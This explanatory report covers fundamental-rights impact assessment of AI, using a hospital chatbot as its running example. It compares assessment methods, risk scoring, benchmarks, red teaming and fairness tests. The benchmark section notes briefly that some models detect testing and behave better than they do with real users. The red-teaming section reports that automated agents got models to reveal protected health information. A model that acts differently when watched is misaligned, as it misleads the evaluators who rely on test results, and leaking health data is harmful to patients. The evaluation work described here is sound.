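Many organisations already carry out the assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk uses of personal data. In principle, this assessment should consider all of people's rights and freedoms, so a second assessment looks redundant.

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out a separate method for researchers who apply for EU funding. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes the reason for a separate method. Assessors who examine rights other than data protection through a data protection assessment end up justifying their decision in data protection terms, which "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for those other rights. Mantelero adds that these rights get limited attention in practice.

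At the hospital, a data protection officer would ask whether the chatbot collects more than it needs, how long it keeps the messages, and who can read them. Even if all the answers are satisfactory, a Somali speaker can still get the wrong fasting time, because the fault lies in the medical advice and has little to do with how the hospital handles personal data. The officer could note the problem under "risks to people", but the chatbot's approval would still be based on encryption and storage limits. Mantelero instead proposes assessing each right separately, with no overall score, so that good results on privacy can't offset bad ones on health.

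The risk assessments that people described in FRA's interviews dealt mostly with data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, combines a data protection impact assessment with a fundamental rights impact assessment, but asks separately whether each is necessary.

EU legislators have since made it easier to combine the two assessments. Article 27 originally said that the FRIA should "complement" the data protection assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets deployers refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or include parts of them in the FRIA. This makes sense for the description of the triage system, but it is riskier for the section on harm. If the hospital copies in a passage written with data leaks in mind, the weakness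 that Mantelero describes will carry over into the FRIA. Mantelero's note, which is expert advice and not official EU guidance, doesn't discuss the amendment. Its online sources date from the first half of 2024.

### HUDERIA, government questionnaires and company reviews

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors first study the system's context to identify risk factors and decide how much further assessment it needs. They then involve the people whom the system could affect, assess the risks and impacts, and draw up a plan to reduce them and provide remedies. HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, which gives assessors a reason to consider some social effects that are hard to assess against a list of individual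 rights. For example, if courts across a country drafted judgments with the same language model, an assessor could ask how this affected judges' independence, even if no individual defendant had suffered an identifiable wrong.

Governments tend to prefer questionnaires, which civil servants can complete without a human rights consultant. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issued its current questionnaire, the AI impact assessment tool, for federal agencies in 2025. Officials describe the proposed use, its purpose and its expected benefits, then rate a set of basic risks. If all the risks are low, they can stop there. Otherwise they answer more detailed questions on topics such as fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and people's ability to contest a decision. Canada's older questionnaire converts the answers into a score.

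Questionnaires are inexpensive, and every department answers the same questions. They are weakest at the screening stage, because the officials who want the system often also decide whether its risks are low. An official who has never met a patient with poor Swedish may, in good faith, rate the risk of unequal treatment as "low". A second reader from outside the project would catch some of these cases.

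Companies more often review products against their own AI principles or a list of harms. BSR notes that they seldom call this an impact assessment, although it amounts to one. OpenAI's review of GPT-4, for example, considered harms of representation, allocation and quality of service. These terms refer roughly to how a model portrays people, how it affects who gets what, and for whom it works badly.

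Such reviews can be part of everyday business. BSR describes a sales team with a short list of warning signs about the product, the customer and the country. Specialists review any sale that matches one of these signs, and an internal committee can block the sale or demand changes. The committee matters at least as much as the list, because reviewers who can only comment are easy to ignore when a launch date is close. The company can also rewrite its own principles when they get in the way, which is a good reason to add the list of human rights to the review, as BSR recommends.

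### Do these assessments change decisions?

Few organisations seem to do these assessments yet. FRA's report draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviewees were providers, deployers and experts in areas such as asylum, education and employment. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, though some checked for bias. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the duty applied or a template existed, so they provide a baseline for later practice. They cannot show what a structured assessment would have changed, because none of these organisations had done one.

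Several interviewees expected the AI Act to help providers build better systems. FRA's director goes further in the report's foreword, writing that assessing fundamental rights "leads to better-performing technology". This prediction is plausible, since a hospital that looks for failures in Somali will find errors worth fixing, but the same report gives grounds for doubt. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the report's conclusion that self-assessments often fall short because organisations lack knowledge or do the minimum needed to comply.

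BSR has more experience of full assessments and is more positive. It reports that responsible AI staff have found that human rights methods significantly improved how they assess and reduce risks. These are users' impressions of their own work, reported by a consultancy that sells the method, and they don't include a count of products that a company changed or abandoned.

Companies keep most human rights assessments of AI private, so outsiders can rarely check them. BSR wrote in February 2025 that it and others had carried out many standalone assessments of this kind for companies, and that none had been published in full. Google had released an executive summary of one, BSR's 2019 study of a tool for recognising celebrities. In a value chain study also published in February 2025, BSR wrote instead that "few" had been published, and cited Microsoft's assessment of its business cloud and AI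 services. The method doesn't require confidentiality, since full assessments of Meta's plans for encrypted messaging, the streaming site Twitch and Ericsson's 5G technology are public.

To know whether an assessment changed what the hospital did, a researcher would need the plan from before the assessment began, the recommendations, and a record of the hospital's later actions, not just the published assessment. Comparing hospitals that assess their chatbots with hospitals that don't would also mislead, because careful hospitals are probably more likely both to do assessments and to take other precautions. If a company drops a product because of an assessment, there may be nothing left to study, so some successes can go unseen.

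None of this evidence shows how often a rights-based assessment has stopped, delayed or altered a generative AI system, or whether the people at risk were better off as a result. Article 27 could eventually help answer the first question. From December 2027, regulators will receive assessments in a common format, and researchers could compare these with what deployers did, if regulators give them access. But the sample would probably over-represent systems that were deployed, since a hospital that decides against a triage system has little reason to submit an assessment of it.

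## Rating severity and likelihood

By this stage the hospital may have forty possible harms on its list and enough staff to deal properly with five or six of them before launch. To choose which, assessors rate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Methods differ on how to combine the two ratings, and on whether to combine the ratings of different harms.

### What makes a harm severe

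The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use their own terms for the three criteria of severity: "scale" for gravity, "scope" for the number of people affected, and "remediability" for the possibility of putting the harm right. "Scale" is confusing because it has nothing to do with numbers here.

A company that can't act on every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that could not be put right later. Likelihood comes second, mainly to order harms of similar severity, so a possible death doesn't drop to the bottom of the list just because it is improbable. The Principles also treat severity as relative to the other harms on the list, so a company whose worst harm is fairly mild still has to start with that one.

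The three criteria often give different rankings. Bad advice about a blood thinner could cause a patient to bleed during surgery, a grave and irreversible harm, but few patients take blood thinners. Incorrect visiting hours given in Somali could inconvenience hundreds of families, but correcting a web page would fix the problem. In human rights practice, a harm can count as severe on one criterion alone, so the bleeding takes priority over the incorrect visiting hours.

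Remediability also depends on what the hospital does. If a nurse reads the day's conversations every evening, she can ring a patient who got the wrong fasting time and correct it before the operation. This makes the chatbot's mistake less harmful, though no less frequent.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor picks a level on each side, usually out of three, four or five, and the cell where they meet gives the priority. Many versions number the levels and multiply them. On scales from 1 to 4, the hospital might rate four of its harms like this:

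| Right | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Wrong advice about a blood thinner before surgery | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-discrimination | More wrong answers in Somali than in Swedish | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Privacy | A relative reads a patient's messages on a shared phone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to information | The chatbot refuses a harmless question and the patient has to ring the ward | 2 | 1 | 2 |

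This order is sensible, but averaging the scores to give a manager one figure for the whole chatbot is misleading. The average is 5 out of a possible 16, which suggests only minor problems, and a reader could not tell from it that a patient might bleed to death.

Averaging also creates the wrong incentives. If a conscientious assessor adds a fifth right and finds almost no risk to it (1 × 1), the average falls to 4.2, although no patient is safer. The hospital could also reduce the original average to 3.5 by cutting the likelihood of the Somali errors and the privacy breach to 1, even if the advice about blood thinners remained as dangerous as before.

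Even without averaging, multiplying likelihood by severity can give misleading scores. A very unlikely death scores 1 × 4 = 4. A chat window that almost always freezes for a few seconds scores 4 × 1 = 4, and the privacy breach in the table also scores 4. The death would clearly come first under the Guiding Principles, but the matrix ranks all three equally.

The underlying mistake is to multiply ranks as if they were quantities. Severity 4 is worse than severity 1, but that doesn't make a death as bad as four frozen chat windows. If the hospital had numbered its severity levels 1, 2, 5 and 20 instead, the very unlikely death would score 20 rather than 4 and move from second place to above the Somali errors, which would still score 6, even though nothing about the chatbot had changed. Likelihood has the same problem. "Very unlikely" might mean one chance in 10,000 and "very likely" nine chances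 in ten, a ratio of 9,000 to one rather than four to one.

Assessors also need to agree on what the likelihood refers to. Say the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, and patients have 20,000 conversations with it a year. For any one patient, the error is very unlikely. For the hospital, the expected number of errors is two a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86% if the errors are independent. One careful assessor could therefore enter a 1 and another a 4 for the same fault. If the severity rating already accounts for how many people the harm affects, the assessor who enters a 4 counts the number of patients twice.

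A matrix is still a useful way to show forty harms on one page and start a discussion about them. It works better if the hospital assigns a priority to each cell by hand instead of multiplying severity by likelihood. For example, the hospital can decide that every harm in the highest severity column needs a named person and a plan, however unlikely it is.

### Adding up points in Canada

Canada's federal government uses a much more elaborate scoring system. Departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026 it has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points, meaning points for measures that reduce or manage the risks:

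| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine which of four levels the project falls under. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%. The department may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

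A hypothetical department wants a language model to help decide who receives a disability benefit. The project collects 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it on Level III. The department has 61 mitigation points, but these don't lower the risk score, because the 15% reduction requires 80% of the 77 available points, or 62 in practice. With one more point, the risk score falls to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the project moves to Level II. The level determines what kind of peer review the system needs and how far people must be involved in the decisions.

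Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, objects that no evidence supports the choice of 80% and 15%. The same is true of most cut-offs in most questionnaires, but the objection is stronger here because the rule gives either the full deduction or none. A sliding deduction would give the department some credit for its first 61 points.

Adding up points also lets good answers in one part offset bad ones in another. A project with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and zero on everything else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. No real project would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how little weight the impact questions carry. They supply less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the questions about data.

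Oddly, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If it buys a system built on somebody else's language model, it may be unable to answer several questions about how the algorithm works, and each unknown answer will make the system look safer. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be more cautious, and would also encourage departments to press their suppliers for information.

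One advantage of the tool is that departments have to publish the result. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps to process claims. The system scored 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, so it got no deduction, was rated Level I, and needed no peer review. A critic who thinks Level I is too low can go through the answers and say which one is wrong.

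The questionnaire was clearly designed for systems that make decisions. A Canadian equivalent of the Swedish hospital's chatbot, which only tells patients when to stop eating, would probably fall outside its scope because it makes no administrative decisions.

### Rating each right on its own

Mantelero's method of May 2026, described earlier as an alternative to a data protection assessment, rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. According to Rijo's summary, the level reflects the likelihood of harm, the number of people at risk, the gravity of the damage and the difficulty of repairing it. The Guiding Principles use the same criteria in slightly different words. Assessors don't convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights.

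For the hospital chatbot, the risk might be rated "high" for health, "medium" for non-discrimination and privacy, and "low" for access to information. The hospital then has to address the health risk or explain why it won't.

In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero explained some of the choices behind an earlier version of the method, which he developed with a group of data protection officers in Catalonia. It has four levels because, with three or five, assessors tend to put everything in the middle. The levels have descriptions instead of numbers because that is the usual practice in fundamental rights law. He said the hardest part was keeping the model simple, since most other models have too many variables and questions. He also accepted that the result will always depend on the skill and judgement of the person who applies it.

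APDCAT now offers the approach as a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

Rating each right separately prevents averaging between rights, but an assessor can still average different incidents within one right. The hospital's privacy rating assumes an ordinary embarrassment, such as a sister reading about a skin rash. If a violent husband reads his wife's questions about ending a pregnancy, the severity is at least 3 and probably 4, and the disclosure cannot be undone. An assessor who considers both cases and settles on "medium" has averaged them, which the method is meant to prevent. Rating each incident separately and using the highest rating for the right would be safer.

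The method also makes systems hard to compare. If one chatbot is rated "high" on health and "low" on privacy, and its competitor is the other way round, a hospital can't tell from the ratings which to buy. Averaging the ratings would produce an answer, but only by assuming that health and privacy matter equally, and the hospital's board ought to decide openly how much each matters. A regulator with two hundred assessments to review has a stronger case for using a single score, if only to decide which to read first.

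### How other frameworks combine risks

In *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024), Schmitz and colleagues compared twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes. "Aggregation" here means combining ratings of different risks, such as unreliability and unfairness, into an overall result. Most frameworks encouraged assessors to rate individual risks numerically, while four relied entirely on descriptive scales. But the numbers were mostly scores attached to descriptions, such as one point for "little to no impact" and two for "moderate". Few frameworks suggested measurable quantities, such as the number of people affected.

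Far fewer frameworks explained how to combine the numbers. Those that did used one of three rules: take the highest score, take the average, or add some scores and subtract others. Under the highest-score rule, the hospital's chatbot gets an 8, so the overall score still reflects the health risk. However, a chatbot with four risks that bad would also get an 8, and the hospital's score would not change if it fixed every problem except the worst one.

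None of the rules adjusted the weight of each risk to the setting. Occasional wrong answers about opening hours from a museum's chatbot matter far less than occasional wrong answers about anticoagulants from a hospital's. Schmitz and colleagues found a trade-off between fixed rules, which make results comparable but ignore the setting, and tailored assessments, which take a lot of work and depend more on who carries them out. They recommend that experts in each field set weights for typical uses in advance, and that assessors justify any departure from them. Ten Swedish hospitals could then compare their chatbots on the same terms. Even with these weights, a very good privacy score could offset a dangerous health score, so the experts would also have to set a maximum health risk that applies regardless of the other scores.

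### Modelling the risks of a general-purpose model

The developer of the hospital's underlying model has a harder job, because it doesn't know which patients, wards or questions will be involved. Large developers mostly rely on safety frameworks, documents in which they commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability in tests. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison of these documents with international risk management standards, notes that the frameworks often don't state how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. For example, a model might solve half the problems in a hacking test, but the developer still has to work out how many more companies will lose money to hackers as a result.

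Quantitative risk modelling is meant to fill this gap. Nuclear engineers have long used a version of it called probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same two components for AI, building scenarios and then quantifying them, and says the practice is still at an early stage.

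The most detailed attempt so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. In each scenario, the yearly risk is the product of four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

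An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its probability of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each calculated on the assumption that the previous step worked.

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so one attempt in ten succeeds. At $200,000 per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. Suppose AI then raises the step probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the number of groups to 120 and the attempts per group to 12, while damage per success stays the same. No single number has grown by more than a quarter, but the expected damage is now about $52 million a year. Errors multiply in the same way, so an estimator who is slightly too pessimistic about every factor will be far too pessimistic about the total.

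Unlike the ranks in a risk matrix, these factors are real quantities, so it makes sense to multiply them, but they are hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues took the figures for attacks without AI from threat reports and past cases, which are patchy because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. To estimate the effect of AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine agreed, and they considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each factor, they imagined an AI system able to solve a particular test problem, and gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Each expert made about 50 of these sets of estimates per round.

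Covering all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make them in the roles of five different experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew random values from everyone's ranges and multiplied them. This gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for amateur phishing. These estimates are extremely uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the human experts expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times larger. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities. Most of the gap came from open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers,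 for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies, are probably less reassuring than they look. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI, and that alone can lower the result. For open-ended quantities, the model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, the average is about 24. Cutting only the highest value, to 20, lowers the average to about 11, which roughly halves the estimated risk even though the most likely value is still 10.

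Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones they studied. The structure can still be used with new test scores and better estimates.

An expected value, like the hospital's matrix, can rate very different risks the same. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion dollars and the certain loss of a million both have an expected loss of a million dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes several levels of method, from naming the worst case at the lowest to plotting a family of curves at the highest. The curves show the probability of each level of harm and how confident the analysts are in that probability, so they distinguish a rare catastrophe from steady small losses. The paper also warns that experts can give too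 much weight to a recent and famous failure, and that a simulation based on poor estimates produces poor results.

### Numbers and professional judgement

Murray and colleagues' best argument for using numbers is that they make disagreement visible. At the hospital, a pharmacist and a nurse might both call it "unlikely" that a patient would act on wrong advice without checking. Asked for a figure, the pharmacist might say one patient in a thousand and the nurse, who has met more patients, one in ten. They could then discuss why their estimates differ. The hospital can also check a forecast of two dangerous answers a year against the next year's conversations, which it can't do with the word "unlikely". Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from descriptions to numbers for reasons like these.

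Many of the things that matter in a rights assessment, however, have no natural unit. Cyberattacks suit this kind of modelling because the researchers could express the damage in dollars. A refused asylum claim and a leaked diagnosis have no such common unit, so anyone who adds them up in a formula has to invent one. Schmitz and colleagues make a similar point about transparency. An assessor could measure the length of a system's documentation, but a long manual doesn't mean that a doctor understands what the system can't do. They conclude that assessors still need descriptive evidence.

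The two options are fairly similar, since the experts in the ransomware study also used professional judgement but had to express it as a range. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure, a mistake that a verbal rating could have hidden.

Numbers make sense for anything the hospital can count, such as conversations per year, the share of wrong answers in a test (with a margin of error for the sample size) and the number of patients on blood thinners. Severity is better described in words, with a sentence of reasons for each rating, and ratings for different rights should be kept separate. The Delphi procedure also works without numbers. The pharmacist, the nurse and a Somali interpreter could rate each harm independently, then discuss only the harms on which they are more than one level apart. If they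 still disagree, the hospital should record all three ratings, because a compromise of "medium" would hide that one of them expects a death.

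## Technical methods: model tests, red teaming, fairness tests and data reviews

The hospital's staff rated wrong advice about a blood thinner as very severe but fairly unlikely. The severity is a matter of clinical judgement, but they can test how often the chatbot gives such advice. Five technical methods could help:

| Method | What the hospital could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark test | How often the model answers a fixed set of medical questions badly |
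| Red teaming | Whether a determined, confused or desperate user can get a dangerous answer |
| Fairness test | Whether the advice changes with the patient's language, sex or way of writing |
| Data quality review | Whether the texts behind the chatbot are correct, current and varied enough |
| Controlled study | Whether patients make better decisions with the chatbot than without it |

Before using any of them, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, and many tests go wrong at this point.

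### From a worry to a number

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) describes a test as an attempt to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For example, a hospital may want to know the share (amount) of harmful medical advice (concept) in a chatbot's replies (instances) to its patients' questions (population).

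Testers first define the concept precisely, then turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and then apply the procedure to actual replies. Political scientists had already worked out these steps for concepts. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, argue that testers of generative AI need to take the same steps for the context of use and for the metric. The hospital's version might look like this:

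| Step | Concept: harmful medical advice | Context: use by real patients | Metric: how much of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Advice that could injure a patient who follows it, or that leaves out a warning the patient needs | Questions about medicines and operations that patients ask in Swedish or Somali in a normal year | The share of these questions that get a harmful reply |
| Turn into a procedure | Two pharmacists mark each reply against written rules, and a doctor settles disagreements | Draw 250 questions in each language at random from a supervised trial | Weight each language by its share of real use and calculate a margin of error |
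| Apply | The pharmacists mark 500 replies | Staff draw the questions and remove names | 2 harmful replies in Swedish and 10 in Somali give a rate of 1.1% |

The 1.1% estimate is weighted on the assumption that one real question in ten is in Somali. Without this weighting, 12 harmful replies out of 500 would give 2.4%, more than double, because Somali questions make up half the sample.

Each step can introduce mistakes. If the definition covers only false statements, the pharmacists will pass a reply that is correct but doesn't tell the patient to ring the ward about a blood thinner. If they see the replies without the questions, they can't judge "you can take it until the day before", which is safe for some drugs and dangerous for others. If the questions come from a medical exam, the result measures only how well the model answers exam questions.

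The framework doesn't help the hospital decide what to measure, or whether 1.1% is low enough to open the chatbot to the public. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that it sets out what testers should do but not how to do it. It is most useful when two tests disagree, because the hospital can find the cell of the table in which they differ.

### Benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, so people can compare the scores of many models on the same tasks. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. For each of 100 cases, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, depending on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. The model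 under test then wrote a plan for the patient, and other language models compared the plan with the list. A plan could fail by including a harmful action or by omitting one the patient needed.

In May and June 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of the plans could have caused severe harm if a doctor had followed them exactly. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, which is more than for even the worst system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a hospital that checked only for false statements could miss most of them. The omission figure may be somewhat too high because the automatic marking often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it.

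Automatic marking is cheap, but it has to be checked against human judgement. In NOHARM, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), another benchmark for medical answers, cites a much worse result from a study in which several language models gave answers absolute scores and hardly agreed (0.04 on a similar scale). The results probably differ because NOHARM's marker only had to match a plan to a list that doctors had already rated. The hospital's pharmacists would benefit from writing such a list before they let a model mark answers.

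The typical failure of a benchmark is low construct validity, meaning that the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% included at least some questions chosen because they were easy to get. Just over half provided any evidence of validity.

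Evaluators can check a benchmark's validity by comparing its results with those of other benchmarks, a method that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes from psychology. Two tests of medication safety should rank chatbots in roughly the same order. Their rankings should match those from an unrelated test, such as one of Swedish grammar, less closely. Otherwise, both medication tests are probably measuring general ability.

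Medical exam questions are often used to test models, but they are a poor guide to safety. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly altered exam questions that 15 models had answered correctly. A median of 94% of those correct answers failed. The changes in NOHARM were milder, and specialists had confirmed that they did not affect the right advice, but every model still did worse.

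The test answers may also have been in a model's training data. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and kept the rest private. They also made two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern. Some models can now detect that they are being tested and may behave better then than with real users, so a good score can overstate their safety.

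### What a clean result means

Suppose the pharmacists mark 500 replies and find none harmful. Reporting a failure rate of zero would be wrong, because a chatbot with a small failure rate could easily pass the same test. If the true rate is p, the chance of 500 harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. At a hospital with 20,000 conversations a year, this result is compatible with up to 120 harmful replies a year.

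If no test produces a harmful reply, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of harmful replies, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 replies, all harmless. Marking them at five minutes each would take one pharmacist 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, it will pass the 500-question test about 95% of the time.

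Even the 0.6% upper bound holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what patients will ask and each adds new information. Fifty questions in ten wordings each provide far less information than 500 separate questions. The bound also applies to patients on average. If only 50 of the 500 questions were in Somali, the upper bound for Somali speakers is nearly 6%.

The hospital can learn more from the same effort by testing its worst harm separately. Suppose 1% of conversations, or 200 a year, are about blood thinners. If 500 varied, realistic questions about blood thinners produce no harmful replies, the upper bound for that topic is 0.6% of 200, or about one harmful reply a year. This is much more useful than an upper bound of 120 harmful replies of unknown severity across all topics, although the test would not cover other drugs, such as paracetamol.

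Most published benchmarks don't include this kind of calculation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Red teaming

Red teamers deliberately look for failures. The organisers recruit people with different kinds of knowledge, agree with them on what counts as a bad reply, and give them time to experiment. Someone else then judges the recorded replies. At the hospital, an interpreter might pretend to be a worried son who insists that "the other nurse said it was fine" to keep taking the tablets.

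For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and engineers wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations. Six medically trained reviewers rechecked the replies. Of the 1,504 replies, 20.1% were inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of inappropriate replies, at 25.8%, compared with 16% for GPT-4.

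This result doesn't show that one patient in five will get a bad answer, because the participants were trying to make the models fail and most patients aren't. A manager could easily misread it that way, which is the typical misuse of red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a team which estimates everyday failures from red-teaming prompts is likely to overestimate them vastly. The hospital could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the chatbot is safe because six colleagues tested it for an afternoon and found nothing. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how common the failure is or that no others exist.

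Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) also call their study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, red teaming, but it is closer to an ordinary evaluation. In late 2024, they asked four public chatbots the same 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

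Because the questions were ordinary, these percentages are better estimates of what patients would have encountered at the time, but they are still rough. With 222 questions, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Only one physician judged each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed, and newer models have since replaced all four.

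The hospital could use the study's categories almost unchanged. An answer was "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example was advice to drink salty broth, which a parent might give to a week-old baby. Physicians could also mark an answer as problematic if it left out important information, failed to ask a necessary question, or was so badly written that the patient might miss the warning. The category for unasked questions is especially relevant to the chatbot, because assessing whether a new tablet is safe requires information about what else the patient takes.

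Software can carry out some of the attacks. In the experiment with altered exam questions, automated agents also got models to reveal protected health information in more than 86% of scenarios. Such agents can try thousands of prompts overnight, but they may miss cases like that of the worried son.

Red teaming is most useful when the team keeps its prompts. The organisers of the ChatGPT exercise later ran theirs on GPT-4o, which came out after the event, and 20.4% of its replies were inappropriate. They also found that 21.5% of the prompts GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately got inappropriate replies from the updated models. The hospital should therefore keep all its prompts, including those the chatbot handled well, and rerun them after an update.

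### Fairness tests

To test a model's medical advice for fairness, a tester changes something about the patient that shouldn't affect the advice and checks whether the advice changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,954 medical cases. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, and rewrote some cases in a more colourful or more hesitant tone. Five models then decided whether the patient could stay at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. For comparison, ten physicians answered many of the same questions, and none saw two versions of the same case.

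On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient wrote in a colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o and two other models, changing the patient's tone reduced accuracy more than changing the patient's gender. This is a problem for the hospital because the way people write depends on their schooling and on how well they know the language. A test that only swapped "he" for "she" would have missed most of the problem.

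The rewriting may have changed the medical facts, since a patient who writes that the pain is "killing me" may well be in more pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 13.0. The comparison with physicians makes this a stronger test than most, although a language model wrote the variations and all five models are now old.

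In a larger study, researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, with no clinical reason.

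Fairness tests typically miss errors that affect all groups equally. If the chatbot gives the same wrong fasting time in Swedish and Somali, it passes. The hospital also needs to check the chatbot's answers against an answer key.

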